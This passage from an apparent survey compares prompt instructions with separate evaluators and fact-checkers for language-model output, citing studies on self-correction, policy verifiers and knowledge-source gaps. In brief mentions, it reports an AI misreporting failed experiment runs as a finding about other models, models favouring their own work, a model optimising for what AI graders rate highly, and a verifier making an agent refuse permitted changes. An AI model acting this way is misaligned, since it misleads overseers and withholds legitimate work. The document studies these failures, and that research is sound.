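| Record | The prompt and the answer | Also a verdict on the text or on each claim |
| Typical failure | The generator ignores or misreads the instruction | The checker passes a bad answer or rejects a good one |

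A developer can ask the generator to explain how it followed an instruction, but the explanation is just more generated text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own errors with their accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanations may not match those results.

Retrieval and self-checking are harder to classify. Retrieved passages in the prompt count as input, because the generator can use or ignore them. Telling a model to check its own answer is also prompting. Although the model examines a finished text, it also controls whether anything changes, and it gets no new information unless the second prompt contains something the first did not.

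A separate language model with its own prompt is an evaluator if a program acts on its verdict regardless of how the generator responds. The developer still relies on an instruction, in this case to the evaluator, so Gaur and Sheth's complaint that prompting is fragile also applies to many evaluators.

### The right guideline in the prompt

*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply a clinical guideline they are given. The test covered Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that follows a manual. Clinicians helped write and check 33 questions (18 multiple-choice, 10 yes/no and 5 open-ended). The models received each question under three conditions: with the right passages, with the right passages mixed with plausible distractors, and with only misleading passages.

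Most models answered every multiple-choice question correctly but did worse on the yes/no questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70% of those right, Claude Opus 4.1 got 80%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo got 90%. No model correctly answered every question that required reasoning, even though the guideline text was mostly unambiguous. For example, many models answered that it was appropriate to give patients feedback on their writing in the first session. Therapists typically do not give specific feedback in that session, though they may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible.

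With so few yes/no questions, the gap between 70% and 90% is only about two answers. The published scores also don't separate the three kinds of passages, so misleading ones may account for some of the errors. The FACTS test, which used many more documents, is stronger evidence that models make mistakes even when the prompt contains the right source.

An evaluator would not necessarily fix the error about feedback. The two clinicians who reviewed the answers called the question a grey area, and an evaluator that interpreted the manual the same way as the generator would pass the same answer.

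### The argument that self-checking is not enough

The cheapest remedy is to have the model review its own answer. The argument against relying on this has four steps:

1. A review raises accuracy only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.
2. To do this reliably, the model must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. If the model never learned a fact, or learned it wrongly, it has no basis for telling them apart.
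4. The review adds no outside information, so the model still lacks the fact afterwards.

If all four hold, a model cannot reliably correct its false beliefs without an outside source.

The first premise is arithmetic, and it is more demanding than it looks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

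where *a* is the accuracy before revision, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. It still lost about 1 point of accuracy, because 89% of its answers had been right to begin with. A model that starts at 90% needs a recovery rate more than nine times its harm rate to gain anything. The same arithmetic applies when an outside evaluator triggers the revision.

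The third premise is strong when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model's own feedback cannot identify information that the model lacks, and that correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. For example, a model that has wrongly learned that Curie taught at Oxford will probably confirm it when asked.

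However, many errors have other causes. A model may write in a long sentence that Curie taught in Oxford, but answer Paris when asked directly. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution. The argument is therefore much weaker for puzzles than for facts, yet researchers have mostly tested it on puzzles and mathematics because those answers are easy to mark.

### What the early experiments found

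*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA tests recall of facts.

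| Test | GPT-3.5 alone | After two reviews | With answer key | GPT-4 alone | After two reviews | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score fell when the models reviewed their answers without the answer key, but rose above its starting point when the key was used to decide when to stop. The models could evidently produce some better answers but could not tell when to stop revising. The gains on CommonSenseQA exaggerate this ability, because a model that keeps switching among a few options will eventually pick the right one. The GPT-4 tests used only 100 or 200 questions each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

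*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with criticism from a sound verifier. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved. The verifier's criticism named the first error. In the last column, GPT-4 received no criticism but had up to 15 fresh attempts, and the verifier accepted any valid one.

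| Task | GPT-4 alone | Own criticism | Verifier's criticism | Verifier, fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4's mistakes as a judge were mostly rejections of correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on worse ones. In Blocksworld it rejected only 15% of valid plans, and its own criticism helped, but it still fell far short of the verifier. This shortfall is in line with the earlier result for GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023).

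These failures are easy to see because a program can check the answers. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that on tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, where nobody can write a sound verifier, people can easily make the mistake of thinking a language model is as good a critic as any other.

### Newer models check themselves better

The early results do not hold for all newer models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3% by having the model review its own plans, without an outside verifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68% to 89.5%. The review prompt repeated the preconditions and effects of every action and told the model to check each step of the plan in order, which is roughly what the verifier VAL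 does in code. A majority vote over five reviews brought the results close to those with a perfect verifier.

The improvement came from checking each step of a finished plan against rules the planning prompt had already given, so the review prompt did not need to supply new facts. On a harder set of delivery problems, however, accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

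*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After one review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

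Self-checking barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge written by specialists. The model corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, a gain of about one point. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained about 7 points each, from 13.5% and 16.5%. Part of that may be luck, since a model that drops a wrong option will sometimes pick the right one. Still, the contrast with SAT fits the argument that self-checking helps most when the model can work out from the problem itself whether its answer is right.

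Zhang's results are less favourable. Among 29 open-weight models, most of them fairly small, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Revision also produced large gains, such as Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although 17.4% is so low for school mathematics that much of that gain may come simply from a second attempt. Zhang also compared five wordings of the instruction to revise, using 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and forceful instructions to change the answer lowered it more than neutral ones.

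*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Li (2026), who found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. A strong model avoids the easy errors, and those it still makes are harder for it to recognise.

### Models tend to like their own work

A reviewer also needs to be impartial. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. Such a model would keep its own draft even when it had a better version available, which is a serious problem for self-checking.

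An example from Epoch AI's previous round shows how such an error can survive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the report against the logs would have confirmed the 22% figure, so to find the error, someone had to ask why the runs had failed.

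Having a stronger model judge its own work may not reduce bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce models' preference for their own work and can increase it. But the bias seems to vary with the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

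### One policy, used both ways

The cleanest test would compare giving knowledge to a generator as input with giving the same knowledge to a judge as the standard, and change nothing else. Few experiments do this. Bohnet and colleagues came close, but they used the same model to write and judge each plan. KARLA, which inserts facts from a knowledge base, beat a model that had those facts in its prompt, but KARLA supplied text rather than judging it.

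The closest comparison with a separate judge comes from *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which used 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. The agent, a language model that can book and cancel flights, always had the airline's policy in its prompt. The policy required the agent to refuse a request in 24 tasks. In the other 26, the agent had to make a change after steps such as offering insurance and getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

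PolicyGuard intercepts every action that would change a booking. A separate call to the same model receives the policy, the conversation and the proposed action, and either passes the action or blocks it and explains what is missing. In the main version, this call also receives a checklist for each type of action, which GPT 5.4 wrote from the policy. Another system, ToolGuard, uses fixed code that receives the details of the action but not the conversation.

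The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of the 50 tasks each agent completed correctly in all four trials. This is a demanding measure, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each trial would pass all four only 66% of the time.

| Agent | Policy in prompt only | Plus fixed code | Plus verifier with policy | Plus verifier with policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
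| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 26 | 24 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 37 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 22 | 25 | 30 |

When a verifier had the policy as well as the agent, each model got only one more task right, which could easily be chance. With GPT 5.4, correct refusals rose from 18 to 22 of 24, but correct changes fell from 5 to 2 of 26, so the verifier mostly made the agent more reluctant to act. With the checklist, the agent refused correctly in all 24 cases and still completed 5 changes.

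The checklist contained no information beyond the policy, but the agent's prompt did not include the checklist. Some of the gain may come from a clearer statement of the rules, which a developer could also have put in the prompt. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by returning each action to GPT 5.4 for a second look with the same policy and checklist, and they report that the separate verifier was more reliable. Statistical tests support the gain from the checklist version when the three models are combined, but not the small gain from the policy alone.

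The verifier's input strongly affected the results. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from it, the agent completed none of the 104 trials that required a change, because the verifier could no longer check whether the customer had agreed. The fixed code could not check this either, and it made two of the three agents perform worse than they did with the prompt alone.

### When a prompt is enough

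The airline results are also a good argument for prompts, because changing the model helped more than adding a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the policy in its prompt completed 36 tasks, while GPT 5.4 with the best verifier completed 29.

Newer models may narrow the gap further. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and more likely to respect limits set by users. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, it caused fewer bad outcomes than the other frontier models OpenAI tested. It did better still with OpenAI's usual extra safeguards, so OpenAI does not rely on the model's compliance alone. Progress has also been uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra often fails to grasp what the user wants and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's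 impression, but the second complaint raises doubts about relying on evaluators as well as prompts.

Checking sometimes appears to help only because the original prompt was badly written. Huang and colleagues re-examined a test in which a model had to write text using a given set of concepts. Self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt stated the requirement more fully than the original prompt did. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before building an evaluator.

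An evaluator that runs on a prompted model has its own weaknesses. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed checks, notes that PolicyGuard's quality drops when a different model is the verifier. Its reimplementation of PolicyGuard also increased running time by 74%. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which tracks an agent's progress through a whole procedure, acknowledges that its model's judgements are probabilistic. If its verifier breaks down, the agent's action goes ahead, so a developer who needs a firm guarantee would have to block the action instead.

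Prompt instructions work well for tone, length and other preferences, where a lapse does little harm and the developer may want to change the wording soon. They also suit rules that no available evaluator can judge well. An evaluator is worth adding when a violation would do serious harm and the evaluator can detect it, or when the answer depends on facts the generator may lack.

Most of the systems in these experiments both instruct the model in the prompt and check its output. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 40% of drafts break a rule without a good instruction and 5% break it with one. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of violations and rejects no good drafts, and that the generator tries again after each rejection.

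| Arrangement | Accepted answers that break the rule | Drafts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good instruction only | 5% | 1 |
| Checker only | 11.8% | 1.47 |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.04 |

Instructing the model in the prompt reduces violations, and the checker removes most of those that remain. The checker helps less if it tends to miss the violations that the generator commits, which is likely when both are the same model reading the same policy.

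## What can the knowledge source not judge?

An encyclopedia article that never mentions coffee cannot settle whether Marie Curie disliked it, however good the checker is. Graphs and clinical procedures have gaps of the same kind, so developers have to decide in advance what the program does when the source holds no answer. (A checker can also miss evidence that does exist, but that is an error by the checker, not a gap in the source.)

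### False or unknown?

Database researchers have two standard conventions for a statement that the source doesn't contain, such as the coffee claim. The statement is false under the *closed-world assumption*, and its truth is unknown under the *open-world assumption*.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) also uses Curie as an example. If a database lists her only as a Polish citizen, the closed-world assumption implies that she was not Australian, while the open-world assumption leaves this unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a company's staff database, where every employee has an entry. Most large knowledge graphs use the open-world assumption because nobody expects them to be complete.

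Both conventions cause problems if a program applies them everywhere. With the open-world assumption alone, a program can never answer "no". *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes the original paper on the two conventions, which says that the closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose an article says that Curie spent a certain day in either Paris or Warsaw. The article doesn't establish which city, so the program treats both possibilities as false, which contradicts the article.

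One compromise is the *partial completeness assumption*. If the source lists at least one value for a relation, the program treats the list as complete, and if it lists none, the program treats the answer as unknown. If a graph gives Paris as the only place where Curie taught, the program would reject a claim that she taught at Oxford and leave a claim about coffee undecided. But the sample database in the survey lists only two of Curie's awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so the program would wrongly reject a claim that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

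A safer method is to record which lists are complete, or how many entries each should have. Programs can also predict completeness from signs such as a list that has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues report that a combination of such signs predicted completeness well for nine of ten relations, all except spouses, with F1 scores of at least 90%.

None of this helps with the coffee example, because a complete list of someone's dislikes is not well defined. Razniewski and colleagues make the same point about hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should also count as hobbies.

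### How much of a model's encyclopedia can Wikipedia settle?

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied new subjects. For a sample of the articles, another language model extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The percentages in the table cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

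| Links from the first article | Subjects in Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

In the random sample, the model's error rate is 1.2% if unsettled claims count as acceptable and nearly 32% if they count as false. This choice therefore affects the error rate far more than any difference between checkers. If claims about the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article also count as unsettled, Wikipedia supports only about 39% of what the model wrote.

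Wikipedia contradicts a claim only if it contains something incompatible, which is rarely the case for an invented detail about a minor figure. The share of contradicted claims could therefore stay low whether the unsettled claims were mostly true or mostly invented. So the data do not support Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model does not produce more falsehoods about remote subjects and that the evidence merely fails to cover its true claims. Their companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), more carefully describes the unsettled claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell".

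At least some of the claims that a knowledge source leaves open are true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six open, and other vetted websites supported five of those six. But this is a single article, chosen as a demonstration. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays also gives a reason to expect more errors among obscure facts.

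### What each convention rewards

If developers reward a generator for the share of its claims that are supported, they in effect treat unsettled claims as false. Articles one link from Vannevar Bush would score 0.94 on average and articles six links away 0.56, even though the more distant articles contained fewer contradicted claims. Training with this reward would therefore favor writing about well-documented subjects.

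The pressure to write about what Wikipedia covers depends on how much choice the generator has. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not compare answers to a question about an obscure chemist with answers to one about Curie. But the generator can still choose which scientist to use as an example, or which years of a life to describe, and it gets a higher reward for choosing what Wikipedia covers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar effect of ordinary training on human ratings. Because the rated examples mostly concern common subjects, models learn to hedge on obscure questions or to give generic answers that leave out rare details.

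The opposite choice rewards inventions that nobody can check. Under Binary RAR, for example, any answer would pass if there were no documents to contradict it. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding prompts with too few web pages, but that also removed the subjects on which a model is most likely to invent things.

### A third label needs a rule

A checker can avoid both mistakes with a third label, "cannot be settled". Language models do not always use such a label when they should, so the checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) enforces it in code. The program replaces a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" with "not enough information" unless the model has rated at least one passage as pointing that way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. It also replaces "supported" if the evidence does not cover everything the claim asserts. If there are passages on both sides,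 the verdict must be "conflicting evidence".

What to do next depends on why a claim is unsettled. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim and reserves "uncertain" for cases where relevant evidence exists but does not resolve the matter. In those cases, the generator could state the claim more weakly or describe both sides of a conflict. If the source has no information on the subject, as with coffee, the program has to search elsewhere, delete the claim or print it with a warning.

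Whether to print the claim depends on the same balance of harm and good as whether to withhold an answer. If a false claim does *c* times as much harm as a true one does good, and *q* is the share of unsettled claims that are true, printing one has the expected value

q − c(1 − q)

which is positive only if *q* is greater than c/(1 + c). If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, more than half of the unsettled claims must be true. If it does nine times as much, more than 90% must be.

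People can estimate *q*, which the source cannot supply, by checking a random sample of unsettled claims against better records. Developers could also use the expression as the training reward for an unsettled claim. They would then have to keep measuring *q*, because a positive reward would train the generator to write more such claims, including false ones.

### Where coverage runs out

Claims often remain unsettled even when a search finds plenty of pages. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* took 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators had about nine pages per claim from vetted sites, and only two claims had none. They still could not settle 29.2% of the claims. The share was about the same (29.0%) among claims that directly answered the question.

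**People and places.** *FactNet* (2026) links facts in Wikidata to the Wikipedia passages that state them. Of the people in it whose gender Wikidata records, 77% are men. Of its facts about places with coordinates, 34% concern Europe and 5% sub-Saharan Africa. Restricting it to the strongest kinds of evidence, such as the standard fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, slightly raises the shares for men and Europe. A judge limited to that evidence could therefore check somewhat fewer claims about women and Africa.

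**Languages.** *FactNet* found a passage for 79% of facts in languages with at least 100,000 Wikipedia articles, but for only 36% in languages with fewer than 10,000. Part of the gap comes from imperfect matching. People read 500 pages on which the program had found no match, and they found the fact on 24% of them.

English Wikipedia lacks some of what the other editions contain, although Zhang (2025) notes in *WikiGap* that readers tend to assume otherwise. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) found that about 40% of the research publications it studied were cited only in non-English editions.

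**Recent events.** *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) tested RealTiCheck, which searches the web and uses language models to judge what it finds. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. RealTiCheck calls a claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. With a threshold of 25%, its F1 score for supported claims was 0.83, measured against the fact-checkers' verdicts. At 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts.

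These are good results for such new claims. But the fact-checkers also relied on the evidence available at the time, so the scores show that RealTiCheck assesses evidence much as they do, not that its verdicts turned out to be true. It also has only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so it would give "not supported" to both a false rumour and a true report that no outlet has confirmed yet.

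Older facts can also go out of date. In the Japanese test, the answers to 46% of the questions could change, such as whether a headset has a Formula 1 app, so each label applies to a stated date. Giving the checker this date significantly changed the scores of only three of the six models.

**Private matters.** Most of what happens in ordinary people's lives never enters a public source. Razniewski and colleagues point out that a general knowledge base with an entry for every American would be unrealistic and undesirable. A claim about a private person's health or marriage usually stays unsettled, and collecting the records to settle it could invade that person's privacy.

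**Opinions.** A knowledge source cannot settle a statement that is neither true nor false. Annotators judged that 9.1% of the Japanese claims were of this kind, for example because they expressed opinions. The share is much higher in text written to evaluate something. In *Peerify* (2026), a language model classified 356 of 800 claims from peer reviews as subjective, such as judgements of a paper's novelty that the paper itself cannot resolve. Two other models labelled all 800 claims and agreed with each other on 62% of the subjective ones and 59% of the factual ones, so agreement between judges does not indicate that a claim has a factual answer.

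A text can also be slanted without making a false claim. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia from different political viewpoints. The left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 tokens than the conservative ones. Across all topics tested, the viewpoint changed the accuracy of the settled claims by at most 3.6 points. A claim-by-claim checker would pass both versions, although they give readers quite different impressions.

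### Gaps in a procedure

A professional procedure can leave out something important about a patient, just as a knowledge source can leave out a fact. The PHQ-9 has no questions about hearing voices or delusions, which are signs of psychosis. Suppose a patient answers the question about sleep by saying that voices keep them awake. A clinician would stop to ask about the voices, but a chatbot could record the sleep problem, move on to the question about tiredness and still complete the questionnaire perfectly.

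The two conventions apply here too. A checker that rejects every question outside the procedure will block the one about voices. ProKnow's safety measure comes close to this, because it counts any term outside its lexicon against a question. If the checker instead accepts everything the procedure does not forbid, it will also accept "Did you check your dopamine?"

Guidelines have a similar limit because they mostly describe typical patients. A recommendation can match the guideline for a disease and still be wrong for someone who is pregnant or whose kidneys cannot tolerate the usual drug. The generator may also be weak on unusual patients, and a guideline for a common disease cannot correct a failure to identify a rare one. Badhe and colleagues cite a study called MIMIC-RD, in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even with the relevant signs in the prompt.

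Developers can reduce the danger by writing down whom a procedure covers and which remarks should end it. MediSkill-Evo already hands a case to a human when it finds no safe action, and a mention of voices could trigger the same handoff. Such rules help only with gaps that someone has foreseen.

### Search more widely, or leave the claim out

The most direct remedy is a larger source, but the one Saeed and Razniewski tried supported only slightly more claims than Wikipedia. They also checked their random sample against 133 vetted websites, excluding Wikipedia, which supported about 44% of the claims over the whole sample, compared with Wikipedia's 39%. The websites had usable pages on more of the subjects (77.9% compared with 56.7%), but they left more of the claims about those subjects unsettled (42.8% compared with 30.5%).

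Using Wikipedia to judge claims on the subjects it covers, and the vetted sites to judge the rest, raises the supported share to about 57%. That is a large improvement, but more than two in five claims still lack support.

Searching the whole web would settle more claims, but the evidence would be worse. RealTiCheck's macro-F1 score improved by 5.9% when it used only mainstream news, by 14.7% when it used only relevant documents, and by 19.1% with both filters. The open web also contains a growing amount of text written by language models. LLMpedia, for example, has a million pages online, which its makers clearly label as AI-generated and possibly false. A careless checker could use one of these pages to confirm a claim that a model had invented.

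Combined sources can also disagree. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. The researchers then asked about a fact that only the non-English article contained. Five of the eight models found the fact about equally often whichever language the question was in. The other three, all small, had success rates 12 to 18 points higher when the question was in the language of that article. When the researchers changed the English article to contradict the other one, the answers tended to follow the language of the question. A checker built on such a model might give different verdicts on an English claim and its Korean translation, so it needs an explicit rule for conflicts.

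Abstention needs no extra source, but it mainly affects obscure subjects. Deleting every unsettled claim would remove 4% of the claims in articles one link from Vannevar Bush and 43% in articles six links away. Deleting these claims is sensible for medical advice, but a local history would lose much of its content, including some true claims.

A generator can attribute an opinion to someone instead of dropping it. For example, a source can establish that a particular historian thought Curie was the most important physicist of her time, even though no source can establish that she was.

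## How often is the judge wrong, and what do its errors do?

Even when a source could settle a claim, the evaluator can reach the wrong verdict. If the claim is that Marie Curie was born in 1867, the encyclopedia article may contain a misprint, the search program may return an article about a different Curie, or the checker may misread the right article. It helps to measure these errors separately because a better checker won't fix a misprint, and the checker can still misread articles from a larger source.

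### When the source is wrong

Many of the evaluators in these experiments rely on Wikipedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, using 700 facts drawn at random from the English edition. A program called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. People confirmed the contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval: 1.6% to 5.0%).

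The true rate of contradictions is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some. The rate also doesn't measure how many facts are wrong. When two articles disagree, the sampled fact may be the right one, and an error that no other article contradicts isn't counted.

Contradictions within Wikipedia can decide a checker's verdict. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage could accept either date, depending on which page it found. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS, a standard test for fact checkers.

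More than half of the collected contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off-by-one errors, often in years. Programs can't yet find such contradictions reliably on their own. On a test set, CLAIRE, a program for detecting them, scored a contradicted fact above a consistent one only about 75% of the time. It was more useful as an assistant, helping eight experienced Wikipedia editors find 65% more inconsistencies than they found without it.

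### When the search misses the evidence

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tests one checker, a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, on small and large sources. The small sources contained only passages that human annotators had picked out as evidence, while the large one was a full copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages. Of 128 claims that Wikipedia can settle, a single search found all the evidence for 127 in the small sources and for 109 in the full copy. In the full copy, which is the realistic case, the search missed some of the evidence for about 15% of the claims.

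This didn't reduce accuracy on those claims. The checker judged 101 of the 128 correctly either way, presumably because other passages often worked just as well. Accuracy fell on 65 claims that the annotators considered impossible to settle, from 49 correct with the small sources to 14 with all of Wikipedia. In nearly every error, the checker found pages on the right subject and declared the claim supported or refuted. Some of these verdicts may be correct, if the annotators overlooked evidence, but a larger source gives a checker more chances to be overconfident.

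Real-world claims were harder. Each claim had its own collection of archived web pages to check against, but only 39 of the 99 collections contained every page the annotators had cited. The search retrieved all the cited pages for only six claims. Accuracy was 36%, compared with 65% when the checker received the annotators' notes, which were also easier to use than raw web pages.

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, examined 250 errors made by their own fact checker. Search failures were the largest group, and most of these involved a page about the wrong person or thing. They were also the errors in which the system had the most confidence. A page about the wrong Curie can match a claim closely, so a rule that withholds low-confidence verdicts won't catch the mistake. (Dixit and Pandey chose the 250 errors to cover all levels of confidence, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.)

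### When the checker misreads the evidence

With the small sources, the Qwen checker was still wrong on 78 of 293 claims. The source contained evidence on 62 of these, and in 56 cases the checker was given all of it.

One claim stated that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions. The checker received a sentence explaining that the holiday does honour them, and it correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it then gave the verdict "supported". A safeguard changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim, which was also wrong. When ten models judged identical evidence, eight of them gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning.

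Safeguards can add errors. The program's rules overturned 24 verdicts on the 293 claims. Ten of these changes made a correct verdict wrong, five corrected an error, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. The most harmful rule looked for reported speech, using words such as "said" or "declared", and required evidence of who had spoken. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as reported speech because of the word "states".

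In other cases, the checker was arguably right and the label too generous. For example, one passage called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, and the checker did not accept that as evidence that the film isn't horror. The checker also changed 20 verdicts when it received the same 293 requests a second time, even though its settings were meant to make its output repeatable.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested stronger models as judges. Three small models answered 300 questions each, and a person labelled all 900 answers as factually correct or not. Seven language models then judged the answers against short reference answers. The *strict* instruction was to reject anything the reference did not support, and the *factual* instruction was to reject only contradictions and false claims. The table,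 calculated from the published counts, covers three of the judges.

| Judge | Instruction | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 83% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual | 89% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | Strict | 24% | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 85% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | Strict | 57% | 27% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 95% | 65% | 32% |

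GPT-5.4's 43% error rate comes mostly from a mismatch between the strict instruction and the labels. The model followed the instruction literally and rejected true details that a short reference answer did not mention, while the labels recorded whether an answer was true. A developer who wants only grounded text might prefer that behaviour. With the factual instruction, both large models were wrong about one time in eight. Some of these apparent errors may be the annotator's. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the agreement between the two annotators (a kappa of 0.81) implies that they differed on roughly one in ten.

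Checking claims against longer documents seems harder. In *HalluGuard* (2025), the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled test sets. The model's scores ranged from 60% on answers to experts' questions to 90% on the easiest set. Models also tend to err by calling unsupported claims "supported", as Zheng and colleagues found with EAVer.

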